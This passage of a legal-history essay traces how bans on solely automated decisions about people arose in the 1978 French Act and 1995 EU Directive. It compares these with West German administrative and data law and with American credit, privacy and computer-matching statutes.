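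In the second case an official refuses a benefit on a computer's result alone. If the computer has merely compared the claimant's income with a limit, both wordings allow the refusal, because nobody has assessed his conduct. But if the benefit is for people who are making an effort to find work, and the computer refuses anyone who has missed three appointments, the bill would have forbidden the refusal, because it assesses the claimant's conduct and rests on the processing alone. The Act probably permits it, because a count of missed appointments hardly defines his profile. The Act would forbid the refusal if the computer had combined the appointments with his age, address and work history and classed him as unreliable. Parliament therefore weakened the government's rule for claimants refused by the simpler program. The claimant can still use Article 3 to find out that the missed appointments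 counted against him and to explain that he was in hospital for one of them.

The third case is a bank that refuses a loan based on a score. The bill would not have covered this. Under the Act, the refusal is unlawful if the score is its only basis, because the bank is using a profile of the applicant to predict his behaviour. This is true even if he signs a consent form. The bank can avoid the ban by having an employee consider the application, but the Act does not specify how thoroughly. The inquiry had wanted the person to exercise judgment "effectively", and Article 2 contains neither that word nor an equivalent.

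Article 2 would still bind the bank if an outside agency had calculated the score, as SCHUFA did in the German case, because the article concerns what the decision is based on, regardless of who did the processing. The applicant could use Article 3 to ask for the reasoning behind the score, but that article does not specify whether the bank or the agency has to provide it.

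## Why did West Germany's first data laws contain no such ban?

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and West Germany adopted a national one in January 1977, a year before the French Act. But as Djeffal points out, neither German law addressed automated decisions.

German lawyers had been arguing about decisions made by machines since 1959, fifteen years before the Tricot commission began work. Parliaments rarely explain why they left something out, so one has to infer the reasons from the lawyers' debate, which was seldom about whether a human being should make the final decision.

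### Who issues a tax bill that a machine has worked out?

German administrative law centers on the official act (*Verwaltungsakt*), a decision with which an authority settles a person's case, such as a tax assessment or a building permit. Anyone who disagrees with the authority challenges that act. Authorities were beginning to use mainframe computers for high-volume cases such as tax, and Guckelberger's *E-Government* dates the first legal studies of automated decisions to the end of the 1950s. If a machine calculates the tax and prints the bill, it is not obvious that an official has made a decision.

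Karl Zeidler raised the question in his qualifying lecture as a professor at Heidelberg and published his answer in 1959. He died three years later at 39, and Hüther and Lepej (2023), in *Karl Zeidler*, describe him as largely forgotten. Zeidler thought that the machine splits the official act into two parts. One part is still the official's legal act. The other is produced by the machine, and he called it an "administrative product" (*Verwaltungsfabrikat*). In his view, the official who applies the law neither controls this product nor answers for it.

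Zeidler was concerned with mistakes. *Las consecuencias jurídicas de la mecanización de la actuación administrativa* (1962), a Spanish note on the dispute, explains that an official was liable only if he was at fault, but that if an electronic calculator gets a tax bill wrong, there may be no official to blame. Zeidler therefore wanted liability without fault, much as the keeper of a car is liable for the damage it does. Like the French inquiry after him, he had noticed that the person responsible for a decision loses control of part of it, but the remedy he proposed was compensation.

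Two critics replied in a German law journal in 1961. W. Maass argued that using a machine presupposes a human decision, so the act is still a declaration of human will, but one made by several people who share responsibility for it. He said anyone reviewing the act should check the data these people fed in and any changes they made to the program during the run. Müller-Heidelberg went further, arguing that an authority is an institution with certain powers and that it does not matter which physical person acts for it. He thought the letterhead on a notice mattered more than the official's signature, and he concluded that machines raised practical problems but no legal ones.

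Hans Peter Bull defended a similar view in a 1964 book. According to Guckelberger, he attributed the machine's decisions to the administration because the administration had programmed it. In 1978 Bull became West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner.

This was a sensible answer to the question of liability, since a citizen could challenge a wrong tax bill as if a clerk had miscalculated it. But it also removed the reason for a ban. If an authority decides whenever its program runs, there is a human decision behind every notice, and nobody has given up the responsibility to decide. The French inquiry wanted someone to weigh the particular case, which the people who wrote the program could not have done. Zeidler's view of liability doesn't help a citizen whose bill is correct under the program but whose situation the programmers never considered, and his critics offer little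 help either.

Niklas Luhmann, later a famous sociologist, was then an official at a research institute in Speyer. Someone who suspected that computers were not worth their cost had suggested that the institute look into it. In *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, Luhmann (1966) soon moved beyond both that question and Zeidler's. He observed that a decision must be broken into very simple steps before a computer can make it, and that the difficulty then reappears in the design of the whole system. Lawyers were poorly prepared for this because they were used to deciding cases one at a time, after something had gone wrong. A lawyer who joined in the planning had to imagine every possible future case as if it had already happened.

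One of Luhmann's chapters treats both legal decisions and computer processing as conditional programmes, in which a certain consequence follows if certain conditions are met. Anyone who sees a statute this way will be less alarmed when a machine applies it. The comparison works well for a tax table but badly for a rule that tells an official to consider whether an applicant is reliable, because somebody must first decide what counts as reliable.

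Adalbert Podlech, a lawyer, wrote in 1970 that when a computer applies a legal rule, the text actually in force is the program. He concluded, as Pohle recounts in *Zu den gesellschaftlichen Auswirkungen zunehmender Verdatung und Automation*, that programs must meet the same requirements as statutes, so the state has to publish them and courts must be able to review them. Podlech was responding to a problem that later worried Thyraud in the French Senate, that programmers interpret the law for everyone in advance. Thyraud's committee backed a ban, whereas Podlech's answer is closer to Article 3 of the French Act, which gives people the right to know and dispute the computer's reasoning.

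### Easier rules for computers

The Administrative Procedure Act of 25 May 1976 came eleven weeks before the French government introduced its bill, but it made automated decisions easier rather than restricting them. A German authority normally has to hear people before it issues an act that interferes with their rights, and has to give reasons for its written acts. If it uses automatic equipment, section 28 allows it to skip the hearing and section 39 allows it to leave out the reasons, unless the circumstances call for them. Under section 37, a notice produced by a computer needs no signature or official's name, and it can use code symbols if an explanation makes them clear to the recipient.

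There were good reasons for this. Sections 28 and 39 also cover an authority that issues many similar acts, and the typical computer notice of the time was one of thousands. An office that had to invite every recipient to comment on an amount taken from a table would lose most of what the computer had saved, and most recipients would have nothing to add. The reasons would be the same for everyone, so a leaflet could explain them. Anyone who did have something to add could usually lodge an objection within a month, which brought the file before an official. On this view, a person becomes involved only after the decision, and only for those who ask. The GDPR now provides something similar for automated contracts.

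The French ban would not have touched most of these notices either, since they assess nobody's conduct. The two laws conflict in the remaining cases. Suppose an authority's computer cancels a trader's permit because its records show three unpaid fees, but he had paid one of them and a clerk credited it to another trader with the same name. A hearing would quickly clear this up. A court might well find that the circumstances called for one, but the trader would have to go to court to find out. The German exemption depends on the equipment the authority uses, but a hearing is pointless only when there is nothing to discuss.

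### What the first data laws were for

Hassemer recalls in *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes* that Hesse's government was determined to modernise its administration. It planned to computerise all of it by 1980. The planners also warned of "technocratic forms of rule", and the 1970 law reflects that concern. It created a data protection commissioner, whose duties included watching whether computers shifted power between the state's constitutional organs or between the state and the municipalities. It also gave the state parliament a right to information from the new computer centres, for fear that the government's computers would let it overwhelm a parliament that had none. The law applied only to public bodies, so it did not cover a bank's refusal of a loan.

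The year before, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on the microcensus, a regular survey of a small sample of households. A woman had been fined for refusing to answer questions about her holiday trips. The Court upheld the questions because they did not reach into the most private part of her life. But it added that the state would be treating people like things, and so violating human dignity, if it could force them to let it "register and catalogue" their whole personality, even in anonymous statistics.

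The Court's objection to treating a person as a thing is a stronger foundation for a ban than the French inquiry's few lines about feeling and finesse, because it applies however accurate the machine is. German lawyers still use this argument to support Article 22. But the ruling was about collecting information. A computer can refuse someone a loan based on his postcode without cataloguing his personality, while an official who carefully considered a complete catalogue would still violate the ruling. Legislators who took the ruling seriously would therefore limit what the state may ask and store.

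In 1971 a group led by Wilhelm Steinmüller, a law professor, gave the Federal Interior Ministry an expert report on data protection. The report, as quoted by Pohle, defined data protection as the set of precautions against undesirable consequences of information processing, meaning those that run against the goals of society, above all the goals in the constitution. That definition is broad enough to include almost anything. Steinmüller's group wanted to protect Parliament and local self-government as well as individuals and minorities, and it insisted on starting from what organisations actually do with information.

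Others developed this into a theory of how organisations decide. An organisation makes a model of a person by choosing which facts to record, guided by its own interests. It then bases its decisions on the model, which becomes independent of the person. The Swedish politician Kerstin Anér called such models "data-shadows" in 1972. The Finnish lender's points for sex and mother tongue fit this description closely. So the analysis that could have led to a ban was available in West Germany by the mid-1970s, and in some respects it was better than the Tricot report's.

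But it had little influence on the federal law. Pohle says that the legislative debate diverged from the scholarly one early in the 1970s, and the 1977 Act supports this. Its purpose was to protect personal data from misuse when they were stored, passed on, altered or deleted, and making a decision is not one of those operations. The Act did not regulate even the use of data inside the organisation that lawfully held them until the Bundestag rewrote it in 1990. If an employer lawfully stored absence records and then let a computer use them to list people to dismiss, any rule against this would have had to come from outside the Act.

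This is probably the most direct reason for the missing ban, though not a complete one. The French Act is also mostly about files, yet its drafters put the rule on decisions in an opening chapter. In France, an inquiry had raised the subject and the justice ministry wrote it into the bill.

### Personnel files

Employees could look for protection outside data law. From the late 1970s German trade unions campaigned against personnel information systems, which were supposed to compare what a firm knew about each worker with what it knew about each job. The unions relied mainly on the Works Constitution Act of 1972. It gives a works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, a say over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interpreted "designed" broadly, to include any equipment capable of such monitoring. A firm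 also needs the council's consent for any guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. In 1977 the French Communists had wanted works councils to have powers of this kind.

In the 1980s the same court also dealt with employers who used points to choose whom to make redundant, for instance points for each year of age and each child. It accepted points for a first selection but required an individual check before the final choice. This requirement was very close to a ban on solely automated decisions, and it applied whether the employer added up the points by computer or by hand. It may have weakened the case for a special rule about computers. But it did not protect bank customers or tenants, who had no works council or labour court.

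### The census judgment

The next push came from the Census Act of 1983, which required everyone in the country to answer a long questionnaire and allowed municipalities to use the answers to correct their population registers. Many people threatened to boycott the census. On 15 December 1983 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the questions but struck down the use of the answers to correct the registers. It also recognised a right of "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide for themselves who discloses and uses their personal data.

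The Court said this right needed protection because of how decisions were now made. Decision-makers no longer had to depend on card indexes and files compiled by hand. They could call up any item in seconds and combine it with other collections into a partial or nearly complete picture of someone's personality, and the person had no adequate way to check whether the picture was right or how others used it. For this reason, the Court said, no data was trivial any longer. The French inquiry had made the same point in 1975.

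Personality profiles were now a constitutional problem, which they had never been in France. But the Court's remedies concerned the flow of data. The state needed a clear statute, had to use the data only for the purpose for which it had collected them, and had to take organisational precautions. The judgment did not require a human being to make the final decision.

Legal writers generally treat the 1983 judgment as the founding moment of modern German data protection. Pohle calls it the death blow to the debate of the 1970s, because it reduced data protection to an individual's right over their own data and left out groups, institutions and the way organisations build their models. Both descriptions seem fair. The judgment gave people a right that courts would enforce and made legislators rewrite their laws. North Rhine-Westphalia's commissioner, LfD NRW, said it was increasingly urgent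 to change the law in response, and the state had a new data protection law in March 1988. But a right over one's own data does not help someone whom a bank judges by facts about other people.

### The first German limits

This rewriting produced what appears to be the first federal rule against solely automated decisions, in a law about civil servants' personnel files. The government sent the bill to the Bundestag in May 1991. Under its section 90g(4), decisions under civil service law may not rest exclusively on information obtained directly through automated processing of personal data. A parallel clause applied the same rule to state civil servants. The Bundestag passed the law in June 1992, and Berlin's data protection commissioner noted that these were the first detailed federal provisions on personnel files (LfD Berlin, 1992).

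The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Neunten Gesetzes zur Änderung dienstrechtlicher Vorschriften* (1991) gives the government's reasons. It says that data processing in personnel administration has only a "serving role", so its result must not be the sole basis of a personnel decision. This is hardly an argument, because it doesn't explain why the computer should only serve. The general part of the explanation gives a better reason, which is that fitting a personnel file into a standard form shortens the entries and strips them of their context. The resulting picture is coarser and more fragmentary, which can lead to wrong decisions. An entry of forty days' absence, for example, does not show whether the official had one operation or was away every other Monday.

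The bill also reflects the unions' campaign, at least indirectly. The government had committed itself not to introduce personnel information systems that could be used for comprehensive control or to produce personality profiles. It avoided that term for existing systems, saying that the authorities had only "personnel administration systems" because they lacked the databases of jobs that a true information system would need. The union confederation DGB still asked for tighter limits on automated processing. The upper house proposed seven changes to the bill but none to this clause, so the clause was evidently not controversial. The same bill's new rules on soldiers' files lacked the clause, and the government did not explain why.

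A rule covering everyone came only with section 6a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect in May 2001. The section implemented the 1995 Directive, two and a half years after the deadline.

| | French Act, 1978 | Civil service rule, 1992 | Section 6a, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Everyone | Civil servants | Everyone |
| Which decisions | Those that assess human conduct | Those under civil service law | Those with legal effects or a considerable adverse effect |
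| Which computing | Processing that defines a profile or personality | Any automated processing of personal data | Processing that evaluates aspects of personality |
| Exceptions | None | None | The person got what he asked for, or had safeguards and was told |

The civil service rule is the strictest of the three for the people it covers, apart from the French rule for courts. Read literally, it would bar a computer from granting a routine pay rise for length of service.

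Section 6a is much looser. A German lender could have refused the Finnish borrower automatically, as long as it told him so, let him put his case and then reviewed the decision. He could also have asked for the logical structure of the processing. This is closer to the Administrative Procedure Act than to the French ban, because the machine decides first and a person reconsiders if the applicant objects. The Directive allowed such safeguards for contracts, and German legislators extended them to decisions in general.

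### Where the European rule came from

Djeffal traces the rule from France to the 1995 Directive and considers the connection obvious. Pohle doesn't discuss Article 22, but his history suggests that Germany contributed more to the rule. He argues that German data protection grew at least as much out of the dispute over automated administration as out of the American privacy debate. If so, worry about machine decisions was part of German data protection from the beginning, and the French merely put into law what the Germans had been discussing for a decade.

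The dates support Djeffal on the text. No German statute that could have served as a model for the Commission's first proposal of 1990 contained a general ban. The French Parliament wrote "profile or personality" into its Act in 1978, before the 1983 judgment that makes the condition about personality look German. The origin of the civil service rule is less clear, because the bill came a year after the Commission's proposal. German officials may have arrived at the clause by themselves, since the reasons given for the bill mention neither that proposal nor the French Act, and the Bundestag had received an earlier version of the bill in its previous term.

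Pohle's history is more useful for explaining the reasons the Commission gave later. When the Commission defended the rule in 1992, it described powerful institutions that judge a person by his "data shadow" and leave him no influence on the outcome. That sounds more like the German theorists of the 1970s, who had adopted Anér's term "data shadow", than the French passage on *l'esprit de finesse*. The resemblance does not prove that anyone in Brussels had read the German theorists, and the Tricot report had also warned about the power of those who own the machines.

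## Why did the United States not adopt the same rule?

Congress began to regulate files on people in 1970, eight years before the French Act. By 1988 it had passed four important statutes on credit, government records and computer checks of benefit claims, and none of them forbids a computer to make decisions about people. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found no precise American counterpart to the European rule.

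The American scholar Meg Leta Jones offers a cultural explanation in *The right to a human in the loop* (*Social Studies of Science*, 2017), which compares how Europe and the United States made their data protection and privacy laws and what part automation played in each. On her account, Europeans saw automated processing as a threat to a person's dignity, so they gave people a right to have a human involved. Americans valued computers as fair and objective, and their law encouraged full automation.

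American law on police searches supports her contrast. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a suspect who accepted a container with a hidden radio beacon lost no privacy until agents monitored the signal. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, notes that several legal writers, including the judge Richard Posner, concluded that a machine alone cannot invade privacy, though the courts have not settled the point. These writers see no privacy harm unless a person is looking, whereas the French ban treats the absence of a person as the harm. But a search only gathers information, so what Congress did about decisions is a better test.

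### Getting the file right

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated private agencies that sold reports on people to lenders, insurers and employers. Congress wrote special rules for reports whose investigators asked neighbours about a person's character and way of life. A company that refuses someone because of a report must tell him so and name the agency. He can then learn what is in his file and dispute it, and the agency must delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. Agencies generally have to leave out unfavourable information more than seven years old, which gives people something like the second chance that the French investigators wondered about in 1975. The Act does not limit how the lender decides once the file is correct.

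In 1972 the secretary of health, education and welfare, Elliot Richardson, set up a committee of officials, executives, academics and private citizens to study computer records. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), says that most members probably felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds slowly as they heard more than 100 witnesses. They concluded that computers were giving record systems more and more influence over people, who had far less influence over the systems. The French inquiry wrote something similar about power two years later. The American committee also opposed a universal identification number, at least for the time being.

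The committee proposed five principles. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what an organisation records about them and how it uses the information, stop it from using the information for a new purpose without their consent, and correct mistakes. The organisation should make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use.

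None of these principles concerns who makes the decision, although the committee knew of a plan to computerise judgments about people. *Correctionetics*, an appendix to its report by a staff consultant, describes a three-year, federally funded study that the American Justice Institute in Sacramento completed in 1972. The study aimed to design a system that would let prison managers make "completely objective decisions" about the treatment and disposition of offenders. The consultant subtitled the appendix "A Blueprint for 1984", which suggests little enthusiasm for the idea. The "crime coefficients" that later alarmed French senators may have come from plans like this one.

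The Privacy Act of 1974 turned much of the committee's thinking into duties for federal agencies. Agencies had to keep information accurate, complete, timely and relevant, and to restrict its disclosure, whether the system was "computerized or manual", according to *Senate Report No. 93-1183* on the bill. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, told its readers that they could now inspect and challenge their records and sue in federal court.

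When an agency uses records to make a determination about someone, the Privacy Act requires it to keep them accurate and complete enough to be fair to that person. Congress evidently thought unfair decisions came from bad records. The French inquiry had gone further, with its example of the court whose judgments were often overturned, by showing that a conclusion could be wrong even when every figure was correct. The American Act also applies only to federal agencies, so it did not cover banks or private employers.

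### Scoring as a remedy for prejudice

In the early 1970s many American lenders discounted a married woman's wages because she might have a child and stop working. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Much of the discrimination came from loan officers using their own judgment. Companies such as Fair, Isaac, which had been selling lenders scorecards since the late 1950s, presented statistics as the objective alternative.

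Congress largely accepted this, as its treatment of age shows. A lender may count age in an "empirically derived" scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not take points off applicants aged 62 or over because of their age. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules, required the lender to build the system by comparing applicants who had proved creditworthy with applicants who had not, and to retest it periodically. A lender who uses any other method, which the Board called a "judgmental system", may not base the decision on age itself but may ask, for example, whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

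A scorecard may therefore deduct points from a man of 25 for his youth, but a loan officer breaks the law by marking him down out of a belief that young men are unreliable. Article 2 of the French Act bars the bank from refusing him on the scorecard alone but does not stop the officer from acting on that belief.

American law would have given the Finnish borrower roughly what the Finnish tribunal ordered in 2018, but none of what Article 22 adds, such as a right to have an employee consider his application. The lender could have counted his age, since he was in his thirties, but not his sex, and perhaps not his mother tongue if a court had treated it as a sign of national origin. He could also have demanded specific reasons, and under the Board's rules the lender could not simply have told him that his score was too low.

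Most members of the French commission were judges, lawyers or senior officials, and they seem to have assumed that a person who really weighed a case would do so in good faith. When the French inquiry objected that a computer has "no capacity for astonishment", it was comparing the computer with an official who would notice an odd instruction. In America, women who had tried to borrow money had met loan officers who saw nothing odd in ignoring their wages. Thyraud conceded to the Senate that people make mistakes, a milder failing than prejudice.

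Congress, too, overlooked a problem with credit scoring. A lender builds a scorecard from the records of people who got loans, so it contains little about how rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender rejected them out of prejudice, it is hard to tell from the statistics that he was wrong.

### Checking a computer match

The closest American counterpart to the French ban is the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988), which regulates computer matching in stages. In computer matching, an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both. In 1977, for example, HEW compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll to look for employees who were wrongly claiming benefits.

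An agency that wants to check whether people on income support have undeclared savings first needs a written agreement with the agency that supplies the records. The agreement sets out the legal authority, the data involved and an estimate of the money that matching the records will save. A board of senior officials in each agency reviews the agreement. Copies go to two committees of Congress, and the matching cannot start until 30 days later.

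If the computer then finds that a woman on the list has $9,000 in a bank account, the agency may not yet reduce or stop her benefit. An officer or employee must first independently investigate how much money there is, when she had it, and whether she could actually use it for herself. She may, for example, be looking after it for a disabled brother. If the finding is confirmed, the agency must tell her what it found and how to contest it, then wait at least 30 days before reducing the payment, unless public health or safety is at risk.

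| | French Act, Article 2 | American Act of 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to obey | Courts, administrations and private decision-makers | Federal agencies, and state and local agencies in a match |
| Which computing | Processing that defines a profile or personality | Comparison of two sets of records |
| Which decisions | Those that assess human conduct | Refusing or cutting a federal benefit, and other adverse action |
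| What a person must do | Not specified | Investigate and confirm the facts |
| Warning before the decision | None | Notice, and at least 30 days to contest it |
| If the computer is right | The result alone is still not enough | The agency may act on it |

The two rules hardly overlap. Article 2 would not help the woman, because comparing her savings with a limit neither assesses her conduct nor produces a profile. The American Act does not apply to a bank that scores its customers.

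The two laws also give the person different work. The American employee has to find out whether the computer's information is true. The Act does not require him to ask whether the recipient ought to lose the money, and once he has confirmed the facts, a program may apply the limit and stop the payment. Article 2 is more ambitious, because a decision cannot rest on a profile alone, even an accurate one. But Congress was much more precise about what the employee must do. A French bank clerk who glanced at a score and agreed with it could argue that he had made the decision, while an American official who only glanced at a match would clearly have broken the law.

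Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows how a person can correct a machine's error. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Congress loosened the verification requirement in 1990. The Social Security Administration (1997) told its staff that they need not verify a match if the agency's board had found that the information was limited to a person's identity and the amount of federal benefit paid, and was very likely to be accurate. An exception for reliable data makes sense if employees check matches to catch errors, but not if they check them because a claimant deserves a human judge.

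Still, the 1988 Act compares well with West German law of the time, which let authorities skip a hearing because they had used a computer. Under the Act, American agencies had to give people notice and a chance to object because they had used one.

### Does culture explain the difference?

Jones's account fits American credit law well, but the Europe of the 1970s less well. Neither Sweden's data law of 1973 nor West Germany's of 1977 banned automated decisions, and Hesse's government hoped to computerise its entire administration. France had been subsidising a national computer industry since 1966. In 1978, the year of the ban, Simon Nora and Alain Minc published a report to the French president that urged the state to lead the country's computerisation. France's ban then set it apart from other European countries as well as from the United States. The division between Europe and America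 that Jones describes came mainly with the 1995 Directive, so her account better explains why Europeans accepted the rule than why the French wrote it.

America also had a critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, who opposed delegating judgment to machines more firmly than the Tricot report did. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

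In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum separated deciding, which a program can do by following rules, from choosing, which requires judgment. He argued that people understand one another partly because they have bodies, have been children and have lived among other people. He thought a computer could not acquire this understanding, however intelligent it became. When the computer scientist John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He believed some tasks should be left to people even if a machine could do them. He also worried that large programs nobody fully understands any longer give their users an excuse to avoid responsibility.

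The French inquiry had not separated the claim that computers miss things from the claim that people must not abdicate. Weizenbaum did, so his objection does not fail as soon as the machines improve. It is less clear which tasks he would reserve for people. Sentencing a burglar seems to require the kind of understanding he meant, but it is harder to say that about approving a loan for building materials. In a review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". That was harsh, but Weizenbaum should have explained why a defendant should accept a human sentence if the machine's would be fairer.

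Weizenbaum had been a member of the HEW committee, alongside Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor. The five principles nevertheless did not address who decides. Richardson had asked the committee about the harm that record systems might do and about the use of Social Security numbers, and it answered with rules for records. West Germany's omission has a similar explanation. The West German legislators of the 1970s did not share Weizenbaum's view either, although he could be counted as a European voice, having fled Berlin in 1936 at 13.

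American law does reserve some judgments for people. Huq points to the constitutional right to a jury in criminal trials. If a judge may not replace the jurors, a machine presumably may not either. He adds that it is hard to conceive of a fair hearing unless a person listens or reads. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he could not properly examine the risk-scoring program used at his sentencing and that it relied on data about groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the program used public data and his own answers, which he could deny or explain. But it also held that a score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. This limit is close to the one in the French government's bill of 1976 and weaker than the Act's, which keeps such profiles out of a judgment altogether.

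Americans have sometimes distrusted machines for the same reason the French inquiry did. Congress has restricted automated telephone calls more heavily than calls dialled by hand. Jones quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who explained that a human caller would realise that a number now belonged to someone else, while dialling machines "lack human intelligence". Nevada allows cameras to catch traffic offenders only if an officer holds them or they are in a police vehicle or building.

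These rules each deal with one activity, as the credit and matching laws do. Congress never passed a general data protection law covering private companies, so it had no obvious place to put a rule like Article 2. American legislators still regulate one activity at a time. The Social Science Research Council reports a wave of bills, from 2025 into 2026, that require a human in the loop in particular sectors. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the United States among the governments whose AI ethics guidelines endorse human review of important decisions, but a refused applicant cannot enforce such guidelines.

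## How did the French rule become European law in 1995?

Hardly any European country copied the French ban in the decade after 1978. In January 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union and with more members, opened the first international treaty on data protection for signature. The treaty, Convention 108, covers matters such as data quality and the handling of sensitive data, but Djeffal points out that it has no rules on automated decisions. Governments agree most easily on treaty rules they already share, and France was almost alone in having a ban on automated decisions. The Council of Europe added a right concerning such decisions only when it modernised the Convention in 2018.

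Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, names three countries that had such a rule before the 1995 Directive: France, Portugal (from April 1991) and Spain (from October 1992). Only the French rule existed when the European Commission's officials began writing the Directive. The Portuguese and Spanish laws came after the Commission published its first draft in September 1990, so they may owe as much to that draft as to the French Act.

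### A law about trade

The European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) included the draft directive on data protection, another on telephone networks, and a recommendation that the European Community itself negotiate to join Convention 108.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) had a mainly commercial purpose, and it was based on Article 100a of the Community treaty, which concerned the internal market. If a French insurer wanted to send its customers' records to a branch in a country without a data protection law, the French authorities might object, because the customers would lose their rights once the records crossed the border. Under the European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), every member state would protect people to the same high standard, and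 in return none could restrict the flow of data to another member state on the ground that people needed protection.

This explains why a market needed a data protection law, but not why that law needed a rule about who makes decisions. Bygrave's partial answer is that the preamble promised a "high" level of protection and ruled out weakening what national laws already gave. Without a common rule, France could have kept its ban at home, but it could no longer have stopped a customer's file from going to a country where a computer might use it to turn him down. The law was therefore easier for France to accept if it included the ban. But the same argument would apply to any unusual national rule, and the Commission did not adopt them all. It left out the strictest part of the French article, which covered courts.

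The Commission took the Directive's definitions and data quality principles from Convention 108. It needed another model for a general rule on automated decisions, and French law was the obvious one.

### The data shadow

Article 14 of the 1990 draft would have given people a right not to be bound by an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct if it rested only on automatic processing that defined their "profile or personality". It copied the French paragraph on such decisions almost word for word, including the puzzling condition about profiles. The draft left out the French paragraph on courts, perhaps because the Community had little say over how national judges reached their verdicts. Under this draft, a judge could have used an estimate that a burglar would reoffend.

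The ban had become an individual's right, with no exceptions yet. A bank could not have held an applicant to a refusal based on his score alone, whatever he had signed. Benefit claimants would have had the same protection as under the French Act, which covered them against a program that classed them as unreliable but probably not against one that only counted missed appointments.

The Commission justified the right by people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It wrote in 1990 that when powerful institutions decide solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow", the image of that person in their records, this "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes" within those institutions. Djeffal's text attributes the passage to the second draft, of 1992, but its footnote cites the 1990 memorandum, as does Bygrave.

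The French inquiry and the Senate had worried mostly that officials might stop thinking, but the Commission's passage is about applicants who have no opportunity to speak. At a bank counter, a man can explain that his late payments all date from the months of his divorce, but he can't do so if the bank decides from its records. This is a better reason for giving applicants a right than for imposing a ban, because the interest belongs to the applicant, who may not care to use it. It does not explain why the rule should cover only computers, since a clerk who decides from the file without speaking to the applicant excludes him just as completely.

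The Commission's draft for telephone networks went further in one respect, forbidding telephone companies to compile any electronic profiles of their subscribers. The Commission deleted this ban in a later draft, citing subsidiarity, the principle that the Community should leave to member states what they can do well enough themselves. The general directive never restricted making profiles. Bygrave notes that its rule on decisions applies only to how profiles are used, so a credit agency with a lawful ground for holding the data could score millions of people as long as nobody relied on the score alone.

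### Parliament's exceptions

The European Parliament approved the proposals almost unanimously on 11 March 1992, with numerous amendments. Amendment 46 changed the right in two ways.

It allowed solely automated decisions if the person had requested or consented to the assessment, or had a contract, or a relationship of trust similar to a contract, with the organisation. Borrowers would have lost most of the protection, because anyone who applies for a loan has asked the bank to assess him, and a cautious bank could have added a line about consent to its form. A benefit claimant would have kept more of the right because he has no contract with the state, although an office might have argued that he had requested the assessment by applying.

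The amendment also added a right for people to know and challenge the information and arguments used in automatic processing that went against them. This right, which the Commission had left out in 1990, closely resembles Article 3 of the French Act. Parliament was therefore ready to give up much of the French ban in exchange for the French right to an explanation. For a refused borrower, that might have been a reasonable exchange. He would have learnt which facts counted against him and could have disputed them, whereas the ban alone would have put his case before an employee who might simply have agreed with the computer.

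Parliament also persuaded the Commission to drop the distinction between rules for public and private bodies, which Raymond Forni had tried and failed to remove from the French bill in 1977. It also got the Commission to base the law on the "processing" of data instead of the "file". The Commission expected this change to focus supervision more on what organisations did with data. A rule about decisions looks less out of place in such a law than in West Germany's Act of 1977, which dealt with storing, passing on, altering and deleting data.

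### The flesh-and-blood study

In October 1992 the European Commission rejected consent as an exception. It argued that if the two sides are not on equal terms, as when someone is looking for work, neither consent nor the hope of a contract protects the weaker side well enough.

The new version, Article 16, applied on three conditions, which the Commission illustrated with examples.

- **The decision had to be adverse.** Sending an advertising brochure to people selected by computer did not count.
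- **The organisation had to apply the computer's result strictly, without human judgment.** An employer could not turn down an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.
- **The computer had to compare the person with a standard profile that counted as good or bad.** A cash machine that refuses to pay out because a customer has reached his credit limit does not do this.

Under the second condition, the rule still applies when an employee merely carries out what the computer recommends, a point the French Act had left open. The Commission also objected to software that ranks job applicants by their marks in a personality test. Since a ranking does not itself reject anyone, the Commission was evidently thinking of employers who would work down the list from the top. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the SCHUFA score three decades later.

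Article 16 then had two exceptions. The first covered contracts and was narrower than Parliament's version, which the Commission had just rejected. The organisation had to either give the person what he had asked for or protect his interests, which had to include letting him defend his point of view. The Commission explained that a bank using credit scoring could grant loans automatically, but if the score was too low, it might, for example, put off its final answer until it had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

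The second exception, the one that mattered for benefits, covered decisions authorised by a statute that also protected the person's interests. The French inquiry had set aside decisions that must be automatic in any case, without specifying who decides which ones those are. The Commission left that to national legislators.

The Commission added that the share of human judgment in a decision should be proportional to the danger to the individual. Refusing a mortgage would therefore need more of an employee's attention than refusing a store card. But the draft article itself, which a bank's lawyer would have read first, did not include this principle.

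### Expert systems and abdication

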